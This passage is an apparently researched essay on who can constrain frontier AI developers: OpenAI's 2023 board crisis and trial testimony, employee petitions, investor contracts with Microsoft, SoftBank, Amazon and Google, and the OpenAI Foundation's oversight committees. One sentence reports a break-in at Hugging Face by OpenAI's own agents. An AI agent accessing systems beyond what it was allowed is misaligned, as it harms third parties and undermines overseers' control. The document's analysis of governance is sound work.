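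WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, and that its public statement accurately described its decision and reasons. It also found that the directors had rushed, had not given important people notice, had not conducted a full inquiry and had not given Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

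The best-known finding was that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This supports him less than it seems to, because a board can dismiss a chief executive without being compelled to, and the summary does not say whether the directors' complaints were true. WilmerHale also concluded that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal. McCauley's testimony is compatible with this if the safety board episodes mattered to the directors mainly as evidence that they could not trust Altman.

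The investigation's independence is also open to question. McCauley testified that she had doubted Taylor could be impartial about Altman, who had proposed Taylor as a director months earlier. She also recalled Taylor mentioning his many connections to Altman. Sutskever, who had less reason than most to defend the new board, knew of no reason to doubt either man's independence.

On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI found that he had filed his claims too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court therefore never decided whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose. The case also included no claim about whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman. Musk's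 lawyers raised the dismissal to try to show that Altman was dishonest. Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).

The testimony is the best evidence about that week, but most of the witnesses had something at stake. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats, Murati and Sutskever had started their own AI companies, Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI, and Microsoft was a defendant. Their most useful statements are those that go against their own interests, such as Sutskever's admissions about his memo.

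### Why the board lost

The directors' silence about their reasons is a popular explanation for why the firing failed, and it certainly hurt them. Nadella testified that he asked why they had dismissed Altman and never got "a specific answer", according to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI*. He also agreed that a lack of candor would be grounds for dismissing a chief executive, so a few documented examples of it might have made him slower to take Altman's side. Employees who heard only a vague phrase from the board had to rely on Altman's version.

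But the board's silence cannot explain why the two people who knew the case against Altman best gave up on it. Sutskever had written the memo and Murati had supplied most of its evidence, so publishing it would have told them nothing new, yet both signed the letter. Murati told the court that Altman had created chaos and had at times deceived her, but also that she wanted him to stay, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Field reports evidence that she was privately supporting the board's decision while discussing Altman's return with him, so her view at the time may have been less settled than her testimony suggests.

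The board's lack of preparation did more damage. Murati complained that the board had not followed a process that people could trust, and Sutskever told the court that the directors were inexperienced and had received poor legal advice. He had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". A few conversations with senior managers would probably have corrected that expectation, though any of them might have warned Altman. The board also announced Altman's departure before it had a replacement willing to carry on without him. Murati lasted two days, and by the time Shear took over, the argument was about whether the company would survive.

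The pending sale of employees' shares, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, gave staff a financial reason to want Altman back. Kahn noted that investors were threatening to withdraw from the sale, which gave employees a reason to leave or at least to say they would. The testimony doesn't settle whether money motivated them, since few people would volunteer under oath that they had signed for it. Sutskever, whose vested shares were worth about $4 billion, said he was not worried about losing them, and he had voted for the dismissal despite that risk. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, gave a different motive. According to a trial report on Sarkari Forms, she signed because she feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

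The testimony most clearly suggests that Altman returned because employees threatened to leave en masse and Microsoft could hire them all. Sutskever, Murati and the executives who met the board all said they wanted him back because the company would not survive without him. Microsoft made that believable because it had the chips and contractual rights to OpenAI's technology, so a team that moved there could have resumed work much sooner than one starting from nothing. Text messages from that week show Microsoft discussing with Altman and OpenAI's chief operating officer what it would cost to buy out employees' equity.

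Nadella's motives were partly defensive. He testified that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or going to Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said. Microsoft could also have cut off OpenAI's computing power or withheld the cash it had promised, as Kahn pointed out that weekend. None of the witnesses described such a threat, and Microsoft had no need to make one once it had offered OpenAI's staff jobs.

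Nobody knows how many of the signers would have left. Campbell's case shows that some signed because they did not want to move to Microsoft, so the letter overstated how many people wanted to go there. The directors could not tell which signatures were bluffs without refusing the letter's demands.

The directors still had the legal right to refuse to reinstate Altman. After removing Altman and Brockman, the board had four members, and when Sutskever changed his mind, the other three remained a majority. Had they held out, they would have kept control of the nonprofit and the model weights, but only about twenty employees would have remained if everyone who signed the letter threatening to quit had left.

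## When can employees overrule the people above them?

Anthropic gives its staff a class of voting shares, but employees of other frontier developers have no formal say in what their company does. They can still threaten to leave, which was enough to reverse a decision by OpenAI's board in November 2023.

Employees' threat to quit is serious because few people have trained a frontier model and rivals want to hire them. In 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to anyone who wanted to leave OpenAI, according to Fortune. People move between the leading companies even without a crisis. Tomek Korbak worked on safety at Anthropic before joining OpenAI, and the researcher Jacob Coxon worked at both.

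Much of these employees' pay is in shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years, so they also lose money if the company collapses.

### What the 2023 share sale was worth to staff

The share sale pending when the board dismissed Altman valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Nobody has published what a typical employee held, but one later case gives a rough idea. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in spring 2024 after about two years, had vested shares worth roughly $1.7 million, according to press reports. That was about 0.002 percent of the company.

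Suppose OpenAI had broken up and what remained had been worth a tenth as much. Shares like Kokotajlo's would have lost $1.53 million in value, falling to $170,000. For an employee who put the chance of a breakup at 80 percent with Altman gone and 10 percent with him back, Altman's return was worth 70 percent of that loss, or about $1.07 million. These probabilities are guesses, but even if his return had cut the risk by only 20 percentage points, it would have been worth about $300,000.

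Money is a weaker explanation for why any particular person signed the letter threatening to quit. If one more name raised the chance of Altman's return by a tenth of a percentage point, adding it was worth about $1,100 to the signer. Signing also carried very little risk, because the board could hardly dismiss everyone on the list and Microsoft had promised them jobs. Signing therefore made sense both for an employee who admired Altman and for one who wanted to sell shares before the price collapsed.

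Holdings were also very unequal. If all 770 employees had held $1.7 million each, their combined $1.3 billion would have been less than a third of the value of Sutskever's vested shares. Recent hires had mostly unvested shares, which they would lose by quitting, so their threat to leave was credible only if a new employer would make up the loss.

### Campaigns from 2018 to 2026

In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided to finish the contract but not renew it, and then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million, a small sum for Google, although managers had hoped it would lead to much larger contracts. The employees had no way to bind later management to the 2018 decision,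 and in February 2025 Google dropped the weapons pledge.

OpenAI used equity to keep departing employees quiet. It asked them to sign a promise never to criticize the company, and its paperwork said that those who refused could lose their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused, even though it could have cost him $1.7 million. After the news site Vox published the terms in May 2024, Altman said he was embarrassed by them and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Within about a week, the company was releasing former employees from the promise.

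Kokotajlo then helped organize the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024, in which thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff raise safety concerns publicly without retaliation. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that they offered few specifics. The letter suggested that agreements they had signed as a condition of their jobs stopped them from saying more. Kokotajlo's one concrete complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. McCauley's testimony two years later about an unreviewed GPT-4 test in India probably concerns the same episode, and if so supports him. The companies did not adopt the letter's principles, though legislators later took up whistleblower protection.

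Former employees have less leverage because they can no longer threaten to quit. Fortune reported that in 2025 twelve of them asked a federal judge to let them weigh in on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and that a wider group published an open letter opposing the company's plan to free itself from nonprofit control. OpenAI gave up that part of its restructuring plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The former employees supplied arguments and inside knowledge, but the attorneys general had the legal power to obstruct the change.

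Employees raised the issue of military work again in February 2026, when OpenAI and Google staff signed a joint petition, "We Will Not Be Divided", against the use of their companies' AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that can kill without human oversight (Lee, 2026). Within days OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said the agreement respected both limits, and OpenAI revised its wording after further criticism. Most signers had no way to check how the contract would work in practice.

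Staff fared better in a dispute over political donations. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reportedly withdrew his support for Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend without limit) that campaigns against candidates who favor stricter AI regulation (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). He and his wife had promised the group $50 million and had given half by May 2026, when employees pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to explain the company's connection to it. One employee described that meeting as tense in Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

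On June 1 OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the super PAC. The post pleased the staff, although Transformer found that one of the super PAC's operatives had called OpenAI a "corporate funder" with "a say". By July seven employees had given more than $215,000 to a rival super PAC that supports tighter safety rules (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). Around the end of September Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

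*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages and credits staff with making Brockman, the company's president, back down over a donation. The money was his own, so neither the board nor the chief executive had any obvious right to stop him. Backing down also saved him $25 million.

### The Pacing the Frontier petition

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026 with signers at several competing companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It asked nothing of the companies. The signers wanted the option of slowing down later and did not call for a slowdown now.

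More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the open letter. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, put the number from OpenAI at 394. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a first-day tally in which signers made up 9.8 percent of the employees listed on LinkedIn at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI, and 1.9 percent at Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind. With 394 signatures, OpenAI's share would be about 3.8 percent, compared with the 97 percent who signed the letter of November 2023. Nearly a quarter of the early signers were anonymous, according to the copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*.

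OpenAI's management hardly resisted. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, signed the petition, and the company endorsed it. Altman did not sign, but he said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios (2026).

In September, Altman made several announcements that the signers could have welcomed. He told Fortune on September 11 that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, partly because of safety (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). The next day he promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to employees'. He told staff that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work and that he hoped rivals would follow (Free Press Journal, *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*). On September 23 he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before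 and would do so again (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

Nothing public shows that the petition caused any of this. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents became public the week before the petition. Mowshowitz, writing the day after the petition appeared, mentioned a recent podcast in which Altman said that OpenAI had already partly halted work to deal with the problem. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the promise to evaluators as a response to a similar promise from Anthropic. Coxon had also just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI's builders think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had signed the petition, so the two events are not entirely separate, but his resignation drew attention of its own.

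The petition probably made it easier for Altman to talk about slowing down, since he could see that his senior researchers agreed. Showing that it changed a decision would require evidence like the Slack messages behind Lovely's account of the donation.

Later events also suggest that staff pressure was weak. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced a pilot with four outside organizations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described it as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the government, and did not mention Altman's promise. Korbak and his two co-signers, whom OpenAI had dismissed in October,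 had urged the company to keep that promise. If Altman had made the promise because he feared losing staff, he would have had a strong reason to keep it in full.

### The conditions for winning

Let L be what the company would lose if staff carried out their threat, q the chance that they would, and C what it would lose by giving in. Management should concede when qL is greater than C.

More signatories raise L, but their importance to the company matters more than their number. OpenAI now has about 10,500 employees according to LinkedIn, so matching the 97 percent who signed in 2023 would take more than 10,000 signatures, yet losing a few dozen research leads at once might do nearly as much damage. Having a job waiting elsewhere raises q. If employees make a single clear demand, management knows exactly what would end the threat, whereas if they present a list of principles, it can grant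 the easiest one and declare the matter closed. Allies in management lower C, because some of the people deciding already want the same thing.

| Campaign | Numbers | Somewhere to go | Demand | Support in management | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Several thousand | Yes | Cancel one contract | Some | Contract not renewed; weapons pledge lasted until 2025 |
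| OpenAI, November 2023 | About 750 of 770 | Microsoft | Board resigns, Altman returns | Most executives | Won within two days |
| OpenAI exit agreements, 2024 | Few in public | Some had already left | Drop the threat to vested shares | Altman disowned the terms | Won in about a week |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | 13 | Many had already left | Four principles | Little | Principles not adopted |
| Military use, 2026 | Hundreds | Yes | Two limits | Altman said he agreed | Contract signed; limits included, according to Altman |
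| Brockman's donation, 2026 | Seven known donors, others unknown | Yes | End ties to one super PAC | Company distanced itself | Second $25 million dropped |
| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | 394 at OpenAI | Yes | Addressed to the government | Company endorsed it | Effect on OpenAI unproven |

The campaign against OpenAI's exit agreements succeeded even though few people complained in public. Kokotajlo had already resigned, so he could no longer threaten to leave. But every employee with shares would one day leave on the same terms, so nearly the whole company had reason to be angry. OpenAI also gave up little by conceding, since it said it had never used its threat to take back vested equity.

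The military petition raises the opposite difficulty. Its signers could work elsewhere and made two fairly clear demands, and Altman said he agreed with them, but they got only assurances about a contract they could not inspect. Refusing the Pentagon would have hurt OpenAI far more than dropping a clause from its exit paperwork. The list of conditions should therefore include a low C, meaning that the company loses little by conceding. In several of these cases, that may have mattered more than the number of signatures.

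### Whose interests staff protect

One objection to relying on employees is that they protect their own wealth rather than the public. In 2023 OpenAI's directors had a legal duty to a charitable mission, and people whose shares depended on the company's growth overrode them. Those shares also give staff a reason to oppose any safety decision that makes the company less valuable. If a long delay to a model cut OpenAI's valuation by 20 percent, an employee with $1.7 million in shares would lose $340,000.

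Some evidence points the other way. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that OpenAI employees' political donations matched those of its main competitor and went against their own leadership. The seven employees who funded the rival super PAC gave an average of about $31,000 each to support rules that could reduce the value of their shares. That is a substantial sum, but probably a small part of what they own. The petition's signers gave up even less, and a slowdown that applied to every company would leave OpenAI's position against its rivals roughly unchanged.

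Kokotajlo's refusal is much better evidence of concern for the public, because he was prepared to lose most of what he owned. But he was already leaving, and employees who care that much often leave, as Coxon did. Those who remain have, on average, more reason to protect the share price. None of the campaigns in the table made a company cancel a training run or hold back a model.

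## What can investors make a developer do without a vote?

Investors without a vote can still refuse to provide more money. Frontier developers buy computing power long before customers pay for the results, so they keep needing new funding, and investors can ask for something each time. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, and Amazon and Google have no general vote at Anthropic, so their influence comes mostly from contracts.

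### What the contracts contain

An investor can pay in stages and attach conditions to any stage. If it also sells computing power, it can require the company to buy from it, sometimes exclusively. A license lets the investor use the company's technology, even if the two fall out. Consent rights let it block particular steps, such as raising money from someone else. An investor with none of these rights can still decline to join the next funding round, which may worry other potential investors.

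All but the last are specific rights. In Grossman and Hart's account of ownership, the owner keeps any right that a contract leaves out, so the board keeps every decision that the investor's contract does not cover.

Most of these contracts are secret. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), found that at least one cloud company was entitled to advance notice of important decisions at the developer it had funded. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. One cloud company called simultaneous access to models and updates its "core ask".

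The developers had also agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services, an arrangement FTC staff call circular spending. More than one partnership gave the cloud company access to some of the developer's core technology. One cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's output.

The staff worried that such terms could make it harder for rivals to get chips and engineers, make it expensive for developers to change suppliers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information. These are concerns about competition, and the study did not examine who decides whether a model is safe to release. It made no finding that anyone had broken the law. It also does not disclose which company had which term, and it relies on documents from before October 2024, since when some of the terms have changed.

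### Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). The 2019 agreement made Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive provider of computing power and restricted OpenAI's ability to raise capital. By 2023 Microsoft also had an exclusive license to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI could still sell its own products. Microsoft could place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI and take part in "major decisions" that affected sales of the technology, as Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from Nadella's testimony in the Musk trial.

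That last right did not help Microsoft in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman without telling Nadella first. Nadella testified that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to intellectual property but not control of the company, according to Redmondmag (2026).

Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella had some informal influence over who replaced OpenAI's directors. According to GeekWire, Altman and others at OpenAI asked for his views on candidates in the days after Altman's dismissal. He objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom he suggested, later joined the board. Nadella said the board could have ignored him, and legally it could. But Microsoft had just offered jobs to OpenAI's entire staff, so OpenAI had good reason to keep him happy.

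Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's new board in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining the partnership. It probably lost little, since a spokesperson said Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI and hold regular meetings with it.

The nonprofit's strongest formal check on Microsoft was a clause about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Under the original terms, Microsoft had no rights to technology that OpenAI developed after reaching AGI. The nonprofit's board would decide when that had happened, so it could end the company's most important commercial relationship by deciding that OpenAI had reached AGI.

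In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their agreement as part of OpenAI's restructuring. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reports that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last through 2032 either way. Microsoft also received 27 percent of the commercial company, worth about $135 billion, slightly more than the nonprofit's stake.

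Fortune reported that, in return, the agreement ended both the restriction on OpenAI's raising capital and Microsoft's exclusive right to supply computing power, though OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms again on April 27, 2026. Before that, Amazon had announced plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which planned to use Amazon's chips for some of its work. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyzes the company. The new terms, which Microsoft (2026) published in *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*, let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of its technology's progress.

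| Subject | 2019 to 2023 agreements | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud services | Microsoft only; loosened in January 2025 | OpenAI can buy computing power elsewhere | OpenAI can also sell all its products on any cloud, usually on Microsoft's first |
| License | Exclusive, no rights after AGI | Exclusive, through 2032 even after AGI | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | Nonprofit board | OpenAI, if an expert panel agrees | Makes no difference to revenue payments |
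| Microsoft's return | Capped share of profits, plus revenue payments | 27 percent of shares with no cap, plus revenue payments | Remains a major shareholder; revenue payments capped |

OpenAI's directors can still declare that the company has built AGI, but that would no longer end Microsoft's license or the revenue payments it receives. OpenAI gave up the board's power to end them through negotiation rather than a vote, in exchange for the freedom to raise money and use other suppliers.

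### SoftBank's deadline

The Japanese investment group SoftBank used money more directly. On March 31, 2025, it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) sets out a first payment of $10 billion in April and a second of up to $30 billion. The second would fall to $10 billion unless OpenAI completed a "recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026. A waterfall is the order in which different parties get paid. OpenAI stood to lose half of the money if it did not replace its system of capped profits in time.

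OpenAI was already restructuring to a two-year deadline, which SoftBank shortened, according to Reuters' *OpenAI must complete for-profit transition by year-end to raise full $40 billion* (2025). SoftBank's condition concerned how OpenAI divided its profits, not who appointed its directors, so it was narrower than the headline suggests. OpenAI could therefore abandon its plan to escape nonprofit control, as it did in May 2025, and still qualify for the money.

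The deadline also strengthened Microsoft's bargaining position, since OpenAI had to renegotiate Microsoft's old rights before it could restructure. By June, Microsoft was reportedly the biggest obstacle (*A $20 billion clock is ticking for OpenAI*, 2025). It could hold out for better terms, knowing that delay might cost OpenAI $20 billion. Nobody outside the talks knows how much of Microsoft's 27 percent stake resulted from that advantage.

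OpenAI completed the restructuring in October. SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on December 26, which brought its stake to about 11 percent, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

By then SoftBank had little reason to enforce its condition. The March agreement valued OpenAI at $260 billion before the new money, but Microsoft's 27 percent stake implied a value of about $500 billion in October. By a rough calculation, SoftBank's last payment bought about $40 billion of shares. If OpenAI had missed the deadline by a few months, SoftBank would probably still have wanted to pay in full. The condition mattered most in the spring and summer, when OpenAI could not count on SoftBank wanting to do so.

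### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent when the company listed in November 2026, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offering price of $83, Amazon's shares were worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion.

Amazon and Google have accepted limits on how much of Anthropic they can own. Converting its notes into shares would raise Amazon's stake to 23.6 percent, but Amazon can convert them only while it owns no more than 12 percent. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google's stake is contractually capped at 15 percent. It also reports that Google committed in April 2026 to invest $10 billion at once and another $30 billion if Anthropic reached certain milestones. The milestones are not public, so outsiders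 cannot tell whether they concern revenue, computing purchases or the models themselves.

Anthropic's first public filing, in October 2026, showed commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion for computing and infrastructure (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). An amended filing in November showed about $900 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*). The totals do not cover the same contracts, since the amended table leaves out $125 billion to $150 billion of extra capacity on Google's chips.

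Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, a newsletter article, lists the minimum that Anthropic must pay each of its three big cloud suppliers:

| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |

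If Anthropic uses less than it promised Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, which discourages it from slowing down. The $70.7 billion due in the year after September 30 is about $5.9 billion a month, and Anthropic's revenue averaged about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter. But the company also had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. If a pause cut its revenue by a third for a year, it would lose about $23 billion at the third-quarter rate, which it could afford. A pause could cost much more if it frightened lenders and shareholders.

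The cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft also brought in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warns in its filing that these companies may put their own computing needs first and may learn things that help them compete. To depend on them less, Anthropic is leasing its own data centers, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years, and renting up to $120.5 billion of computing power from Musk's company SpaceX. Forlini lists Google and Amazon among the companies that may help finance Anthropic's infrastructure, so it will not be independent of them soon.

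### Why investors rarely carry out their threats

An investor that harms a company also reduces the value of its own stake. If Amazon withheld chips and Anthropic's value fell by a tenth, Amazon would lose about $16 billion on its shares. It would also risk losing its contract, which Anthropic can cancel if Amazon commits a serious breach and does not fix it. Anthropic would suffer more, but Amazon would need a very good reason to accept such a loss.

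Cloud companies can protect themselves from part of the loss if a developer stops buying computing capacity. In internal documents provided to the FTC's staff, one company said that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the capacity or use it for its own work. While chips are scarce, a cloud company can probably find a new customer sooner than a developer can find a new supplier.

Microsoft was in an unusually strong position in November 2023 because it could have carried on without OpenAI. In an interview published that week, Nadella said, "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data." He had negotiated for that ability. At the trial he said Microsoft had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI" and that he had wanted to be sure of access to what the partnership produced.

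Amazon and Google have not shown that they could do the same with Anthropic. The FTC studied their partnerships with Anthropic and one other, and found that more than one of the three gave the cloud company access to core technology. At least one of the two therefore had some access in 2024, but the FTC's report does not show whether that access would be enough to continue Anthropic's work. There is also no sign that Anthropic's staff would move together to either company.

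No public contract, filing or testimony shows an investor ordering a developer to release or withhold a particular model. The closest evidence is the contract that tied a developer's launches to its partner's cloud, which affected when and where a model came out but not whether it did. Microsoft could run its early test of GPT-4 in India without such an order because it already had the model.

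## What can the bodies set over OpenAI and Anthropic do today?

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the commercial company, has the sole power to choose OpenAI's directors, so investors cannot choose any of them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a similar but narrower power. Both bodies exist to protect their company's mission when it conflicts with profit, but doing so would mean overruling managers who know far more about the company.

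### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI is a Delaware corporation headquartered in California, so the attorneys general of both states supervise its charitable side. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. She opened a review in October 2024, when OpenAI wanted to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. A year later she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose a revised plan that kept the nonprofit in charge. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments she obtained. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a signed agreement that neither side can end without the other's written consent.

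The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares called Class N. (Anthropic uses the same letter for shares with almost no votes.) As long as the Foundation holds these shares, its board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Both documents call the power to appoint "sole" but do not use that word for the power to remove, so other shareholders might also be able to remove a director, but only the Foundation could choose the replacement.

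The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, to sell itself, or, with some exceptions for acquisitions, to issue new shares that vote on directors. The Foundation's board could give up the Foundation's Class N shares. Before the Foundation consents to a change of control, or to a charter amendment that takes away its right to appoint directors, it must give California Attorney General Rob Bonta 21 days' notice, and his office can hire experts to examine the plan at the Foundation's expense. The notice requirement does not give the office a veto, so it would probably have to go to court to stop the change.

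On safety and security, OpenAI's charter allows its directors to consider only the mission. Suppose that holding a model back for two months would reduce a modest risk but cost $1 billion in revenue. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the lost revenue against the risk, but OpenAI's directors would have to disregard that loss.

Directors can get around this in at least two ways. The memorandum does not define a safety and security issue, so directors who see the delay as a question of product timing can consider the money. They can also consider money for the sake of the mission, since a director could sincerely believe that humanity is worse off if OpenAI falls behind a less careful rival. OpenAI's executives made a similar argument to the board in November 2023.

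Shareholders have no reason to sue directors for paying too much attention to profit, which leaves the attorneys general to bring such a case. Under the memorandum, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

### The committee that can stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board, not the company's. It can halt a release or require less drastic safety measures. The company and the Foundation agreed to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee when the restructuring took effect. The chair must sit on the Foundation's board and may not sit on the company's.

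If the committee stopped a release and management went ahead anyway, the company would be breaking a contract with its parent. The Foundation could then sue or replace the company's directors, but either step would need its board's support. Gioino (2026) reported in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that nearly every Foundation director also sat on the company's board in June 2026. The Foundation's board also set the committee's powers in a written consent of September 2024, and could rewrite them after giving California advance notice. So the committee has a real veto over Altman and his executives, but it would have trouble resisting the directors.

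Kolter has the right to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information the board regularly gets, plus anything extra it gets about safety. This is generous by the standards of an outside director, but it makes him only as well informed as the board. Nobody told the directors of 2023 about ChatGPT's release, even though they had full board rights.

A less noticed clause could help more. The company must give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees, without charge, when the Foundation needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. A skeptical committee could use this clause to have company engineers rerun a test, or to bring in its own people to examine a model. If management refused, the committee would again need the rest of the Foundation's board to back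 it.

Neither attorney general's document mentions any release that the committee had stopped by October 2025. This is weak evidence about the committee's influence, because managers who expect a refusal may fix a model before they submit it for review.

### One set of directors on two boards

Jennings and Bonta both set a deadline for reducing the number of directors shared by the Foundation and the company. Jennings required that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, stay off the company's board. Bonta's slightly stricter version requires one current Foundation director besides the chair to serve only on the Foundation's board. On a plain reading, an existing director has to give up a seat at the company, and a new recruit would not count.

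OpenAI had until October 28, 2026 to have two separate directors in place. If it missed the deadline, Bonta's office can seek to enforce the company's signed promise. If it met the deadline, the two directors can object, ask difficult questions and record their dissent in the minutes, but on any board of five or more the others can outvote them.

The directors who sit on both boards must also take annual training on their duties to each. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so a company employee helps teach the Foundation's directors how to supervise the company.

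The attorneys general have their own access to information about OpenAI, separate from that of its directors. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. The company must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Voters elect both attorneys general, so Altman has no part in choosing them. But they had the most leverage while OpenAI still needed them not to object. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor whom Gioino interviewed, said that if OpenAI's structure gets in the way of a stock market listing, he would not be surprised if the company asked them to loosen the 2025 terms.

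### Who holds Anthropic's shares

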